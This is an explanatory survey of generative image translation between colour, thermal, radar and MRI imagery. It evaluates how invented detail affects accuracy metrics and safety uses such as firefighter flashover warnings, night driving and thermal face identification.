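The gap was much larger on NII-CU, a set of drone images, where PSNR rose from 17.31 to 26.44 dB. The better generator explains only part of this gain, because ThermalGen also receives a dataset code that specifies which camera's style to imitate, and pix2pix apparently had no such code. When Xiao and colleagues withheld the dataset-specific code, ThermalGen's FID became worse on NII-CU but hardly changed on M³FD, so M³FD is the fairer comparison.

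On FLIR, ThermalGen and pix2pix had the same typical pixel error, about 36 grey levels out of 255. But ThermalGen's FID was less than a third of pix2pix's, so a viewer would probably find its images much more convincing. Xiao and colleagues themselves warn that people might mistake such images for real thermal data where safety is at stake.

On Boson-night, ranking the models by PSNR gives nearly the opposite order to ranking them by FID. VQGAN had the highest PSNR in the table and the worst FID, while pix2pixHD had the best FID and a PSNR 3 dB lower. Pix2pix beat ThermalGen on both measures. Xiao and colleagues blame ThermalGen's result on the very low contrast of the thermal images, which made its output dark and blurred. Stronger guidance from the dataset code lowered ThermalGen's FID from 161 to 116.

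The DDIM baseline had a more basic fault. Xiao and colleagues report that it often ignored the photograph and produced a random thermal scene like those in the training data. Blau and Michaeli had pointed out that the output of such a program could be perfectly realistic, since randomly chosen real images look real. FID cannot detect this fault because it never compares an output with the photograph it was made from. On another satellite dataset, Bosonplus-night, the DDIM baseline had a better FID than pix2pix, 112 against 138, although its PSNR was almost 5 dB lower. A better model can avoid this kind of invented detail. ThermalGen also starts from random noise, but it follows the photograph.

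Some of ThermalGen's errors were avoidable too. DiffV2IR, a diffusion model that its developers had fine-tuned on FLIR, scored 22.39 dB on that dataset against ThermalGen's 17.10, which means about 70 per cent less squared error. The same version scored only 6.80 dB on MSRS, another set of urban images, so its advantage depended on fine-tuning for one dataset. DiffV2IR also scored 22.17 dB on the surveillance dataset LLVIP, where no model trained by Xiao and colleagues exceeded 12.09, but its training data had included the LLVIP test images.

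### Keeping visible objects with SC-Diff

SC-Diff, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, is designed to keep translation from distorting or losing objects. A separate program, SAM3, first labels the people, cars, trees and other familiar things in the photograph, using 17 categories. The diffusion model receives these labels along with the photograph and also uses them in its self-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on every other part. When these layers link part of a car too strongly to the road or the sky, SC-Diff strengthens that part's links to other areas labelled as cars.

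Zhang and colleagues compared SC-Diff with PID, a diffusion model that includes some of the physics of heat radiation, and with older methods:

| Model | M³FD PSNR | M³FD FID | FLIR PSNR | FLIR FID | KAIST PSNR | KAIST FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | 18.07 | 161 | 17.25 | 150 | 19.35 | 170 |
| PID | 20.62 | 94 | 18.07 | 83 | 24.25 | 45 |
| SC-Diff | 20.63 | 63 | 19.15 | 58 | 23.49 | 28 |

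These scores are not directly comparable with those of Xiao and colleagues, who used different image sizes and trained one model on many datasets at once.

In one FLIR example, PID almost erased a bicycle and a pedestrian, while SC-Diff kept them. Both objects were visible in the photograph, so PID's error came from the generator. On FLIR as a whole, SC-Diff improved on PID in both accuracy and realism, which shows that PID was not yet on the limiting curve.

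On KAIST, SC-Diff's images were more realistic than PID's but less accurate, with an FID 38 per cent lower and a squared error about 19 per cent higher. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that pixel scores miss part of an image's visual quality. The tradeoff between accuracy and realism suggests another explanation, that some of the extra sharpness is false. Comparing two models cannot show which is right, because both may be far from the limit of that tradeoff. In either case, SC-Diff's labels add no information about heat.

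### Several answers to one photograph

One advantage of diffusion and flow models over pix2pix is that a user can run them again with different starting noise and compare the results. If 40 per cent of bonnets are hot, as in the car calculation, five outputs from an ideal model would all agree about 9 per cent of the time, and ten would all agree less than 1 per cent of the time. Pix2pix's outputs hardly vary, so rerunning it would not reveal the ambiguity.

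The average of $k$ independent outputs from an ideal model has an expected squared error of $(1+1/k)D_{\min}$, so a single output has twice the minimum error, while the average of ten has only 1.1 times the minimum. The average is less realistic than a single output because it is blurred wherever the outputs disagree, but the blur shows where the photograph doesn't determine the correct output.

This also fits the theorem of Iagaru and colleagues, which applies to consistent generators whose outputs lie close together. The theorem does not apply to a generator whose outputs cover the whole feasible set if the user looks at all of them, but any one of those images can still be false.

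Real models may not produce the right variety. Guidance reduces it, and an unrepresentative training mix can distort it. Iagaru and colleagues warn that disagreement between outputs reliably signals uncertainty only if the model represents the real possibilities properly. Otherwise, its outputs can all show the same false detail. They also used a diffusion model that sharpens satellite images to generate 11 versions from the same input. They report that the versions could contain various details, all of which differed from the true image.

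Neither the ThermalGen comparison nor the SC-Diff one tests this use. Both papers report four image scores, including PSNR and FID, but none measures whether repeated outputs for one photograph vary as much as the real thermal images would.

### Accelerated MRI in hospitals

A related problem arises with Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product from Siemens Healthineers that hospitals already use. It reconstructs MRI scans from fewer measurements, which shortens the examination. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, one type of brain scan took 2 minutes 37 seconds with the product and 3 minutes 51 seconds without it.

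Iagaru and colleagues quote a clinical study in which Hakim and colleagues (2026) tested the product. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 per cent of cases, and it matched or exceeded that of the standard version in 95.7 per cent of the accelerated scan sequences. But 84.8 per cent of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3 per cent. Some important structures, including the hippocampus, also had less clear outlines.

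These percentages cover more than invented detail, since they include many artefacts that a doctor would recognise as faults. But in two patients, the accelerated images looked slightly better overall and less noisy than the standard ones, and also showed new marks in the temporal lobes that could pass for disease. MRI is an easier case than colour-to-thermal translation, because the scanner measures the tissue directly and the physics linking the tissue to the measurements is known. The doctors could also check the marks against other scans from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, which confirmed that neither patient had a lesion where the marks appeared.

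## Can a generated thermal image warn firefighters of danger?

In 2018, Yun and colleagues proposed using generated thermal images to predict flashover for firefighters in smoke-filled houses. Doctors can check a doubtful mark on an accelerated MRI scan against another scan from the same examination, but a firefighter in a smoke-filled house has no second image to check and may have less than a minute to act. The team's published tests do not show that such a warning would be reliable, and several later projects have used real heat sensors instead.

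### How flashover happens

Flashover is the nearly simultaneous ignition of almost all the exposed combustible material in a room. Hot gas collects under the ceiling and heats the furniture below until it catches fire. In *Real-Time Flashover Prediction Model for Multi-Compartment Building Structures*, Tam, Fu and colleagues take a gas temperature of 600 °C as the threshold, although nine earlier sources give values from 450 to 771 °C. The air supply also matters, because a fire in a closed bedroom can run short of oxygen and cool, then grow again when somebody opens the door.

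The warning signs include rising heat and flames rolling across the ceiling. According to NIST's *How AI Could Alert Firefighters of Imminent Danger*, firefighters can easily miss them while carrying heavy equipment and searching for victims in smoke. Firefighters have to crawl to avoid the heat, and cover only about 3 metres in 10 seconds. At that pace, a 55-second warning gives them time to crawl about 16 metres, slightly more than the length of the single-storey house that Tam and colleagues simulate.

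### Forty frames from training fires

Yun and colleagues worked within a US Department of Homeland Security programme to equip firefighters with wearable sensors, and wanted to replace the hand-held thermal camera with an ordinary body camera. Two Texas fire authorities supplied videos of training fires with both colour and thermal views. The team took 40 matching pairs of frames, trained a conditional GAN with a U-Net and a PatchGAN on 30 of them, and kept 10 for testing. The trained generator needed less than a tenth of a second per frame, fast enough for the augmented-reality glasses the team had in mind.

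The test frames ran from the start of a fire to flashover, within a period of 200 seconds. The generator drew tables, sofas and light smoke from an early frame, and hot smoke from a very dark one. The team then measured how much of each generated image had each colour, and treated the colours as temperature bands:

| Colour | Fahrenheit | Celsius |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0–100 | −18 to 38 |
| Green | 100–200 | 38 to 93 |
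| Yellow | 200–300 | 93 to 149 |
| Red | 300–500 | 149 to 260 |

The reported warning, "as early as 55 seconds" ahead, came from the growth of the red and yellow areas.

### Does the warning follow from the images?

This method works only if the generated image shows heat where a thermal camera would have recorded it. The paper shows three examples but gives no measure of error. The team had the true thermal frame for each test frame, so they could have compared its coloured areas with those in the generated image without lighting another fire.

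The colours also have to correspond to real temperatures. Yun and colleagues took the bands from the thermal camera's display and report no comparison with thermometers in the room. A thermal camera can see partly through smoke, so one pixel may combine radiation from the smoke and the wall behind it. The paper also defines yellow as the average of the red and green counts, so an image that was half pure red and half pure green would count as half yellow without containing any yellow.

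The hottest band ends at 260 °C, far below the usual flashover threshold of 600 °C, so the method cannot follow the temperature up to the threshold and has to infer flashover from how fast the hot areas spread. This could work, because a fire usually grows quickly before flashover, but it requires a rule for when to give the warning, and the paper states none. Anyone who already knows when flashover occurred can find an earlier point where the curve started to climb. The curve may also be coarse. Ten evenly spaced frames over 200 seconds would be about 22 seconds apart, leaving only two or three in the last 55 seconds.

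The paper does not report how often false alarms or missed flashovers occurred. It could hardly have measured false alarms, because the videos show fires that did flash over. The 55 seconds is a best case, and the paper gives no average or worst case.

The paper also doesn't state whether the test frames came from fires absent from the training data. If all 40 frames came from one fire lasting 200 seconds, they would be about 5 seconds apart, and most test frames would have a nearly identical frame in the training set. The generator could then show the right heat by reproducing what it had learned from that frame, which would not help in an unfamiliar house.

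### What the generator might do with dark smoke

Suppose black smoke appeared in the training fires only late, when it was already hot. Both the L1 loss and the discriminator would then reward the generator for drawing black smoke in red. In a real house, smoke that has drifted down a long corridor may still be black after losing much of its heat. The generator would probably draw this smoke red too, and the firefighter would get a false alarm.

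The opposite error, drawing a hot scene as cool, is more dangerous. A nearly black video frame could show an unlit room with a small fire, or a room full of thick smoke shortly before flashover. If most of the black frames in the training data showed unlit rooms, the generator would tend to draw both scenes as cool. Yun and colleagues' generator drew hot smoke from a very dark frame. This was presumably correct for that fire, but the heat may have come from the training examples rather than from anything visible in the frame.

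A firefighter who gets a false all-clear has a reason to stay and finish searching the room. Rising heat might still prompt a retreat, but it is easier to dismiss when the device indicates no danger. False alarms are harmful too, because a crew might leave a casualty behind or, after several false alarms, stop responding to them.

Yun and colleagues suggest giving firefighters only the predicted time of flashover, without the thermal image, to avoid overloading them with information. This would keep their view clear, but they could not notice if the image did not match the room.

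### The case for reading heat from smoke

Yun and colleagues base their idea on a skill of experienced firefighters, who judge a fire by its smoke, even in very dark conditions, and "can imagine a thermal image through a regular color image". A network could plausibly learn some of this skill. The team calls its tests preliminary and its training videos limited, but also says the work can be applied as "a real-world solution".

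It is uncertain how reliably firefighters can predict flashover. Christopher Brown, a NIST researcher and volunteer firefighter, told NIST that observation is the fire service's biggest tool for doing so, but that it can be "very deceiving" because a fire may look quite different from inside a building than from outside.

If the look of smoke does predict flashover, a network could learn to predict flashover directly from colour video. The generator works from the colour frame alone, so its thermal image cannot contain evidence about this fire that the frame lacks, and a red patch in that image is not an independent sign of danger. Real thermal images may still help during training, because the network can learn from them which kinds of smoke tend to be hot.

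This distinction is easy to miss, even for researchers who work on fire prediction. Tam and colleagues describe the 2018 method as enhancing infrared images, although its input was ordinary colour video. The 2018 paper may have encouraged the misunderstanding by calling its method "image enhancement".

### A larger system from Ottawa

Li's (2021) master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Dual-Attention Generative Adversarial Network and Flame and Smoke Analysis*, addressed some of these problems. It used about 1,800 pairs of images from 17 fire experiments. The thermal images had a fixed colour scale from 7 to 1,127 °C, so each colour always meant the same temperature and the scale extended well past 600 °C.

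In Li's system, one network generates infrared frames from the colour video, and another predicts what the next frames will show. The system then applies an explicit rule. It predicts flashover if the smoke averages more than 600 °C, its coolest part exceeds 450 °C, and the flame is heating up by more than 15 °C per second. Li reports predictions up to 51 seconds ahead, with an accuracy of 94.5 per cent.

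The infrared images were confidential. Li writes that the colour-to-infrared network worked perfectly on them, but publishes scores only for a different task, turning aerial photographs into maps. On that task, the network reached a PSNR of 14.9 dB, against 14.2 dB for pix2pix. These scores don't measure the error, in degrees, of the generated infrared images.

All eight fires in the flashover test reached flashover, so the test could not show how the system would handle a fire that did not. Three of the eight have the same labels as fires in the dataset for the frame-predicting network. Li states that the eight recordings were for testing only, but the matching labels leave some doubt about how independent the test was. In the later journal version, *RGB image-based hybrid model for automatic prediction of flashover in compartment fires*, Li, Ko and Lee (2022) more cautiously describe the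 model as a research tool for studying feasibility.

Researchers from both projects later worked with real thermal sensors. For *Dynamic fire and smoke detection and classification for flashover prediction* (2021), Huyen, Yun and colleagues, including Bustos and Lu, combined ordinary cameras with inexpensive infrared sensors. They report that the sensors closely followed the trends recorded by radiometers and thermocouples, the kind of check that the 2018 paper lacked. In Canada, Mozaffari, Li and colleagues used infrared video from full-scale room fires for *Vision-Based Prediction of Flashover Using Transformers and Convolutional Long Short-Term Memory Model* (2024). Using real sensors removes the need to guess the heat from colour, though the change of approach doesn't prove that generated images had failed.

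### Measuring jet flames

A flame's size should be easier to measure than its temperature, because a photograph often shows much of the outline. Pérez-Guerrero, Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Computer Vision-based Characterization of Large-scale Jet Flames*, tested this on industrial jet fires, in which escaping fuel burns as a long flame. A flame that reaches other equipment can start a chain of worse accidents, so engineers need its dimensions to set safety distances.

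The team trained pix2pix on 195 pairs of colour and infrared images of propane flames and tested it on 89 images of flames from a different-sized nozzle. Two programs then traced the flame's outline in the real and generated infrared images, and the team compared the results with measurements from the experiments. The ranges below cover both programs.

| Measurement | Average error, real infrared | Average error, generated infrared |
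|---|---|---|
| Length, first test | 4.6–5.1% | 7.3–10.7% |
| Length, second test | 2.9–3.3% | 4.5–4.6% |
| Area, first test | 5.5% | 7.4–25.8% |
| Area, second test | 7.2–8.2% | 30.1–35.2% |

The generated images gave fair estimates of flame length but often poor estimates of flame area. With an error of 35 per cent, a flame of 10 square metres could be measured as 6.5 or 13.5. The worst results came from the second test, where the flames were harder to see in the colour images. Pérez-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the generator left out parts of these flames.

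The errors might be larger in actual use. Some generated images were much too bright, which caused serious faults in the traced outlines, so the team corrected their brightness. But the correction uses the brightness of the real infrared image, which a plant with only colour cameras would not have. The size of the training set is also uncertain, because another passage in the paper gives 432 images, split into 389 for training and 43 for validation.

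Pérez-Guerrero and colleagues write in their discussion that the method does not perform adequately for flame area, but they conclude that the models could be "employed with confidence" with visible cameras. Their results for area fit the discussion better than the conclusion.

### Wildfire temperatures from colour alone

Marinaccio and Afghah (2025), in *Seeing Heat with Color*, attempted the harder task of predicting temperatures in degrees. Their system, SAM-TIFF, is not a GAN. It works on drone photographs of wildfires and is trained on the radiometric images in FLAME 3. During training, a teacher network receives colour and thermal images and learns to outline the fire. A student network receives only the colour image and learns to reproduce the teacher's outlines and predict the recorded temperatures. After training, the drone needs only the student network and a colour camera.

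The best versions predicted the temperature of about 69 per cent of fire pixels to within 25 °C, but were off by more than 50 °C for about 15 per cent. Marinaccio and Afghah note that high-end thermal sensors for drones can be accurate to within 2 °C.

These figures cover only pixels inside fire outlines that software had drawn using the thermal data. In use, the student has to find the fire by itself, and it did this much less well. Its outlines overlapped the reference outlines by 47 per cent at best, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area. If both outlines enclosed equal areas, that overlap would leave about 36 per cent of the fire outside the predicted region.

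The student performed particularly poorly on images that showed only smoke and trees. This matters for one of the tasks that Marinaccio and Afghah mention, checking that burnt ground has cooled enough not to reignite. Hot ground without flames may look much like cool ground in a photograph, and the temperature scores do not cover areas outside the fire outlines.

The data split also makes the test easier than real use. The researchers pooled 1,512 sets of images from four burn areas, trained on 80 per cent and tested on the rest. They do not report keeping any whole burn area out of training. Frames from the same flight can look nearly identical, so the test probably measures how well the model handles new views of fires it was trained on. Its error on a new fire could be much larger.

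The paper also does not compare the student model with a simple baseline, such as a program that gives every fire pixel the average temperature of its burn. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the model's accuracy comes from the photograph and how much from having learned what these fires were usually like. Still, Marinaccio and Afghah measured their model's errors against recorded temperatures, which Yun and colleagues did not do.

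### Predictions from heat detectors

P-Flash, which NIST researchers described in 2021, instead predicts flashover from temperatures measured by a building's heat detectors. Most of these detectors are reliable only up to about 150 °C, so the one nearest the fire usually fails long before flashover. P-Flash then uses the temperature trend from before the failure and readings from detectors in other rooms.

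The team could not burn thousands of real houses for training data, so it simulated the fires. It also tested P-Flash on temperatures from 13 real fires that another organisation had lit in a house with the same layout as the simulated one. P-Flash did well on living-room and kitchen fires, but it almost never predicted flashover when the fire started in a closed bedroom. Temperatures rose nearly twice as fast in the real fires as in the simulations. Testing only on simulated fires would not have revealed this weakness.

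Tam and colleagues then built P-Flashv2, trained it on a larger and more varied set of simulations, and tested it on the same 13 fires. Another successor, FlashNet, handles many floor plans instead of one. NIST's *AI May Come to the Rescue of Future Firefighters* reports FlashNet's results.

| System | Simulated fires | Accuracy in simulation | Result in real fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Flash | 5,041 in one house | About 86%, 60 seconds ahead | Good in open areas, very poor in closed bedrooms |
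| P-Flashv2 | About 110,000 in one house | 87.7% at 30 seconds, 89.5% at 60 seconds | 82.7% at 30 seconds, 85.6% at 60 seconds |
| FlashNet | More than 41,000 in 17 kinds of building | Up to 92.1%, 30 seconds ahead | Not yet tested in August 2022 |

Overall accuracy gives missed flashovers and false alarms equal weight, but the NIST researchers consider missed flashovers worse. Wai Cheong Tam said that in developing P-Flash, they prioritized "minimizing or, better yet, eliminating false negatives", meaning missed flashovers. NIST reports that FlashNet missed fewer flashovers than the systems it was compared with.

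Eleven of the 13 real fires flashed over. With the 60-second setting, P-Flashv2 recognised 10 of them a minute before flashover and all 11 by 45 seconds before. This is encouraging, but 11 fires are too few to show that misses are rare.

False alarms were more frequent. Two kitchen fires never flashed over, and the team tested eight moments from each. P-Flashv2 wrongly predicted flashover at 10 of the 16. Tam and colleagues explain that these two fires started in wall cabinets, while all the simulated fires started on the floor. Up to 150 °C, the temperatures also looked much like those in kitchen fires that did flash over.

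The choice of training data may have contributed. Only 25,853 of the simulated fires reached 600 °C, and Tam and colleagues took all their training examples from these. Their "no flashover" examples therefore came from fires that had yet to flash over. The training data included no examples of fires that grew and then died down, as the two kitchen fires did.

Heat detectors solve only part of the problem Yun and colleagues set out to address. P-Flashv2 needs a detector in every room and retraining for each new layout, whereas a body camera moves with the firefighter. But P-Flashv2 uses measured temperatures as inputs, and its published tests include fires from outside the training data, so readers can see when it fails.

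Since 2022, researchers have tried to make such predictors work in more buildings. *A Cost-Effective Data-driven Approach to Flashover Prediction across Diverse Residential Layouts* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) adapts a model trained on some home layouts to others. Small real fires are an alternative to simulations as a source of training data. *Real-time forecast of compartment fire and flashover based on deep learning* describes a model that predicts flashover 20 seconds ahead after training on 21 burns in one-fifth-scale rooms.

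NIST's Andy Tam told Federal News Network that the team planned to build houses and burn them, with the model running in the fire alarm control unit. In April 2025, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Smart Firefighting* still listed flashover prediction as a tool in development, with tests in controlled settings. It also stated that firefighters rely solely on their experience to recognise flashover.

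## What goes wrong when thermal or radar images are turned into photographs?

When a network turns a thermal or radar image into a photograph, it starts from a real measurement of heat or radar echoes but makes up the colour, lettering, markings and fine texture. People tend to treat a photograph as a record of what was in front of the camera, so they may take these details as real. A raw thermal or radar image looks strange enough to remind them that it needs interpreting.

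Supporters of translation argue that people read photographs faster than thermal or radar images. Kuang, Sui and colleagues write in *Thermal Infrared Colorization via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2018) that colouring thermal images can make them easier to view and shorten reaction times. You, Jia and Xu make a similar case for radar in *Unpaired Object-Level SAR-to-Optical Image Translation for Aircraft* (2025), because an aircraft in a radar image appears as separate bright clusters without a clear outline, which only experts can read easily. Both arguments are plausible, but neither team tested how quickly or accurately people read the translated images.

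Some structure does carry over between sensors. *FreqID-Control* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared matched pairs of thermal and visible face images with random pairs. In both datasets, the coarse structure of a thermal face corresponded to that of its own photograph. Fine detail corresponded less reliably, and mostly along the edges of facial features.

### Learning to drive at night from daytime pairs

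Kuang and colleagues built an early conditional GAN for driving scenes, TIC-CGAN. Its generator is based on pix2pixHD, and it is trained with a 70 × 70 PatchGAN and an L1 loss. A third loss encourages smoothness, and a fourth compares the output with the true photograph using the internal values of an object-recognition network. The team trained it on 33,399 daytime pairs from the KAIST dataset and tested it on 29,179 others. It reached a PSNR of 15.85 dB, or a typical error of about 16 per cent of the brightness range. An earlier network without an adversarial loss scored 14.6 dB and blurred the cars and trees.

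TIC-CGAN distorted the scene badly when the car carrying the camera turned, probably because few training images showed turns. In video, the same object could also change colour from one frame to the next, since the same heat reading can match several colours. Viewers can at least tell from this flicker that the colour is a guess, and smoothing it away would make the video more convincing without making the colours more accurate.

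Drivers would need such a system mostly at night, when a colour camera can't record the daytime view that the network is meant to produce. Kuang and colleagues applied their daytime network to night-time thermal images and showed five selected examples, in which it recovered more detail than the earlier network. Thermal images have less contrast at night because the surroundings settle towards a similar temperature, so they differ from the daytime images the network was trained on, a problem known as domain shift.

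Bhargava, Prajapati and Chakraborty (2022), in *Thermal infrared image based vehicle detection in low-level illumination conditions*, tried three ways to reduce this shift. In the most successful, a CycleGAN made daytime thermal images look like night-time ones. The team then trained TIC-CGAN's network on these imitations, paired with the real daytime photographs. To test the results, they ran YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, on translations of 200 night scenes containing 987 labelled vehicles:

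| Image given to the detector | Detections that were correct | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Translation by the daytime network | 56% | 34% |
| Translation by the best new method | 68% | 61% |
| Real colour photograph taken at night | 86% | 65% |

The new method found many more vehicles than the daytime network, but about a third of its detections were false alarms, compared with 14 per cent for ordinary night-time photographs. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that noisy patches in the generated images cause false alarms. They also note that most test scenes were well lit, which helps the colour camera.

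### Which objects survive

Other teams trained on separate collections of night-time thermal images and daytime photographs instead of matched pairs. *Thermal Infrared Image Colorization for Nighttime Driving Scenes with Top-Down Guided Attention* (2021) introduced one such network, PearlGAN, along with pixel-by-pixel labels for some of the thermal test images, so that researchers could measure which objects were preserved in translation. In *Nighttime Thermal Infrared Image Colorization with Feedback-based Object Appearance Learning*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2023) used these labels to test their network, FoalGAN, which trains more often on images with small objects when it translates them poorly.

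A recogniser trained on ordinary street photographs labelled each translated image. The table gives the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, as the shared area divided by the combined area, for the FLIR driving dataset:

| Object | Real night photograph | CycleGAN | PearlGAN | FoalGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 95% | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Person | 40% | 67% | 84% | 94% |
| Car | 57% | 79% | 89% | 96% |
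| Bus | 70% | 1% | 0% | 22% |
| Traffic light | 9% | 2% | 4% | 57% |
| Traffic sign | 5% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

The best translations preserve roads, people and cars well. People and cars often stand out in thermal images, so the network has real evidence of them. Buses do much worse than in the real photographs. Luo and colleagues say their network handles large objects badly because it does not model relations between distant parts of the image.

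The overlap for people counts pixels, so a distant pedestrian barely affects it. A detector test counts each person, and FoalGAN did well on that too. YOLOv7, a later version of the detector that Bhargava and colleagues used, scored 84.6 out of 100 for people on FoalGAN's images, 21.0 on CycleGAN's and 8.3 on real night photographs. This seems to contradict the vehicle test, in which the real photographs did better.

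The labels may explain part of the difference, because each test favoured one of the sensors. Bhargava and colleagues labelled vehicles in the colour photographs, so a correct detection of a car hidden in the dark would count as a false alarm. The FLIR dataset has labels only for its thermal images, so any misalignment between the two cameras lowers the score of the colour photographs. Neither team included a detector trained directly on thermal images, which would need no translation.

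Pedestrians can still disappear in the translated image. *Memory-Guided Collaborative Attention for Nighttime Thermal Infrared Image Colorization* (2022) shows a scene where every rival method failed to draw plausible pedestrians beside a car, and Luo and colleagues show another. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens. In FoalGAN's own failure cases, the pedestrians are present but their faces look unrealistic.

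### Traffic lights and signs

A traffic light's colour matters more to a driver than its outline, but a thermal camera does not record colour. The position of the warm lamp is a clue, since red is normally at the top. Luo and colleagues trained FoalGAN to follow this rule by adding a loss that compares the colours in the upper and lower halves of generated lights with those in real photographs. They also flipped some lights upside down and swapped red for green, because green lights were scarce in the training data.

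FoalGAN drew the correct colour for 60 of 457 traffic lights (about 13 per cent) in the FLIR images and 17 of 144 (about 12 per cent) in images from the Czech city of Brno. The rival methods got none right. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the tiny temperature difference between red and green lights in most of the images. FoalGAN produced many lights that the recogniser could identify as traffic lights, but a driver could not rely on their colour.

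Road signs have a similar problem. The letters and background of a painted sign are often nearly the same temperature, so the thermal image may show little more than a blank disc. FoalGAN's overlap for signs was 4 per cent on FLIR and 28 per cent on Brno. Even a perfect score would not show that the speed limit on a sign was right, because the recogniser only has to find the sign.

*UTA-Sign* (2025) takes a safer approach by sketching the signs from both thermal video and the signals of an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel. The sketch can still contain errors, but the event camera has measured some of the detail missing from the thermal video.

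It is still unclear whether newer generators preserve small objects. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026), which turns daytime colour photographs into night-time ones to train detectors, discusses two recent diffusion-based translators. They preserve the layout of a scene better, but their developers did not address whether small or partly hidden pedestrians stay in place. The same uncertainty applies to a driver's display, where a missing pedestrian matters much more than in a training image.

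### Faces that heat does not determine

Researchers also translate thermal images of faces, mainly so that security services can identify people in the dark. A thermal image shows the rough shape of the head and the pattern of warm and cool skin. Li and colleagues state that pigmentation and fine visible texture cannot be determined from it, and that their system's output for such features is "generated plausibly rather than recovered".

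In *Thermal to Visible Image Synthesis Under Atmospheric Turbulence*, Mei, Mei and Patel (2022) use StyleGAN2, a network already trained to generate realistic faces. They leave StyleGAN2 unchanged and train a second network to convert the thermal image into its input. They explain that StyleGAN2's output always has the statistics of a natural image, whatever the input. When they blurred and distorted the thermal images to simulate air turbulence over a long distance, the system still produced sharp faces. A sharp face from this system is therefore little evidence that the thermal image was good.

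Researchers usually measure identity preservation in two ways. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of generated faces that software matches to the right person when it picks the closest match from stored photographs of known people. In verification, software decides whether two images show the same person by checking whether their similarity passes a threshold. Researchers set this threshold so that, for example, only 0.1 per cent of pairs showing different people pass, and report the share of same-person pairs that pass.

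| System | Dataset | Rank-1 | Verified at 1% false accepts | Verified at 0.1% false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues (2022), with simulated turbulence | VIS-TH | 48% | 11% | 3% |
| Mei and colleagues (2022), with simulated turbulence | ARL-VTF | 46% | 26% | 11% |
| Attribute-guided diffusion (2025) | SpeakingFaces | 86% | 65% | 33% |
| FreqID-Control (2026) | MCXFace | 97% | 13% | 1% |
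| FreqID-Control (2026) | SpeakingFaces | 97% | 90% | 64% |

The attribute-guided results come from *Multi-Attribute guided Thermal Face Image Translation based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2025). The test conditions differ, so the table shows a general improvement but is not a fair ranking.

FreqID-Control's results on MCXFace show why Rank-1 accuracy can mislead. The test set contained only ten people, so a random guess would be right about 10 per cent of the time. For a Rank-1 match, the correct photograph only has to score higher than those of the other nine people. Verification needs a single threshold that works for every pair, and some pairs of different people evidently scored so high that a threshold strict enough to reject them also rejected almost all the true matches.

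If the test results carried over, investigators who searched 10,000 photographs with the threshold set for 0.1 per cent false accepts would get about ten false matches. The right person would match 64 per cent of the time at the SpeakingFaces rate and about 1 per cent at the MCXFace rate. The search might produce leads at the SpeakingFaces rate, but a match alone would be poor grounds for naming anyone.

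The scores may also overstate the system's performance. FreqID-Control is trained to produce faces whose features match the thermal input according to an identity network that started from ArcFace, a standard face recogniser. Li and colleagues also used ArcFace to score the results, so some of the improvement could come from details that suit this kind of recogniser. They scored only images in which software detected a valid face.

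Extra information can narrow the range of possible faces. *MTVDiff* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds depth measurements and a text description, and reports Rank-1 gains of up to 8.9 per cent. But someone must already know the details in the text. If an investigator guesses that an unknown suspect has a beard, the generator may draw one, and the picture will seem to confirm the guess.

A generated face contains no evidence about a person's identity beyond what was in the thermal image and the system's other inputs. Mei and colleagues argue that generating one is still useful because existing face-recognition software can process it without changes. However, FreqID-Control's identity network already places thermal and visible faces in a common feature space, so software could compare them there without generating a face. This would also avoid showing witnesses a portrait whose skin tone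 and eyebrows came from the generator, since they might recognise someone by those features.

### Checking a generated photograph against radar

Radar translation has an advantage over the other two applications because the input often shows the boundaries of fields, roads and water. *SAR-TopoGuard* (Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) uses these boundaries to check a generated photograph. It defines "topological hallucination" as structure that the generator invents, removes or displaces, such as field patterns or road-like strokes that the radar does not support.

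SAR-TopoGuard works with existing generators and needs no training. It first produces five candidate photographs from one radar image. For a diffusion model, it changes the starting noise, and for a GAN, it leaves dropout switched on. It then scores each candidate $\hat{y}$:

$$S(\hat{y})=\text{GMC}(\hat{y})-5\,\text{HFI}(\hat{y})$$

GMC is the correlation between edge strength in the candidate and in the radar image, after slight smoothing to reduce speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar. HFI is the share of the candidate's edge strength that lies where the radar image is flat. A candidate with a GMC of 0.30 and an HFI of 0.10 scores −0.20, while one with 0.35 and 0.15 scores −0.40. The method would choose the first because it has less unsupported detail, even though its edges match the radar less well overall.

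The method then reduces unsupported detail in the chosen image. It makes a blurred copy and adds back the fine detail in proportion to a weight $M$, which depends on the radar's edge strength $g$ at each point:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{final}}=\hat{y}_{\text{blur}}+M\,(\hat{y}_{\text{best}}-\hat{y}_{\text{blur}}),\qquad M=\frac{1}{1+e^{-5(g-0.1)}}$$

Where the radar is completely flat, $g$ is 0 and $M$ is about 0.38, so the method still keeps more than a third of the fine detail. Speckle raises $g$ in many textured areas, and Sarkar and colleagues note that the filter therefore acts mainly on large flat regions. Both facts help to explain the modest gains:

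| Generator | Test images | PSNR before | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | Autumn | 11.36 dB | 0.060 dB |
| Pix2pix | Summer | 10.43 dB | 0.012 dB |
| Pix2pix | Winter | 13.10 dB | 0.077 dB |
| COP-GEN, a diffusion model | Winter | 8.91 dB | 0.33 dB |
| COP-GEN Beta | Winter | 9.64 dB | 0.16 dB |

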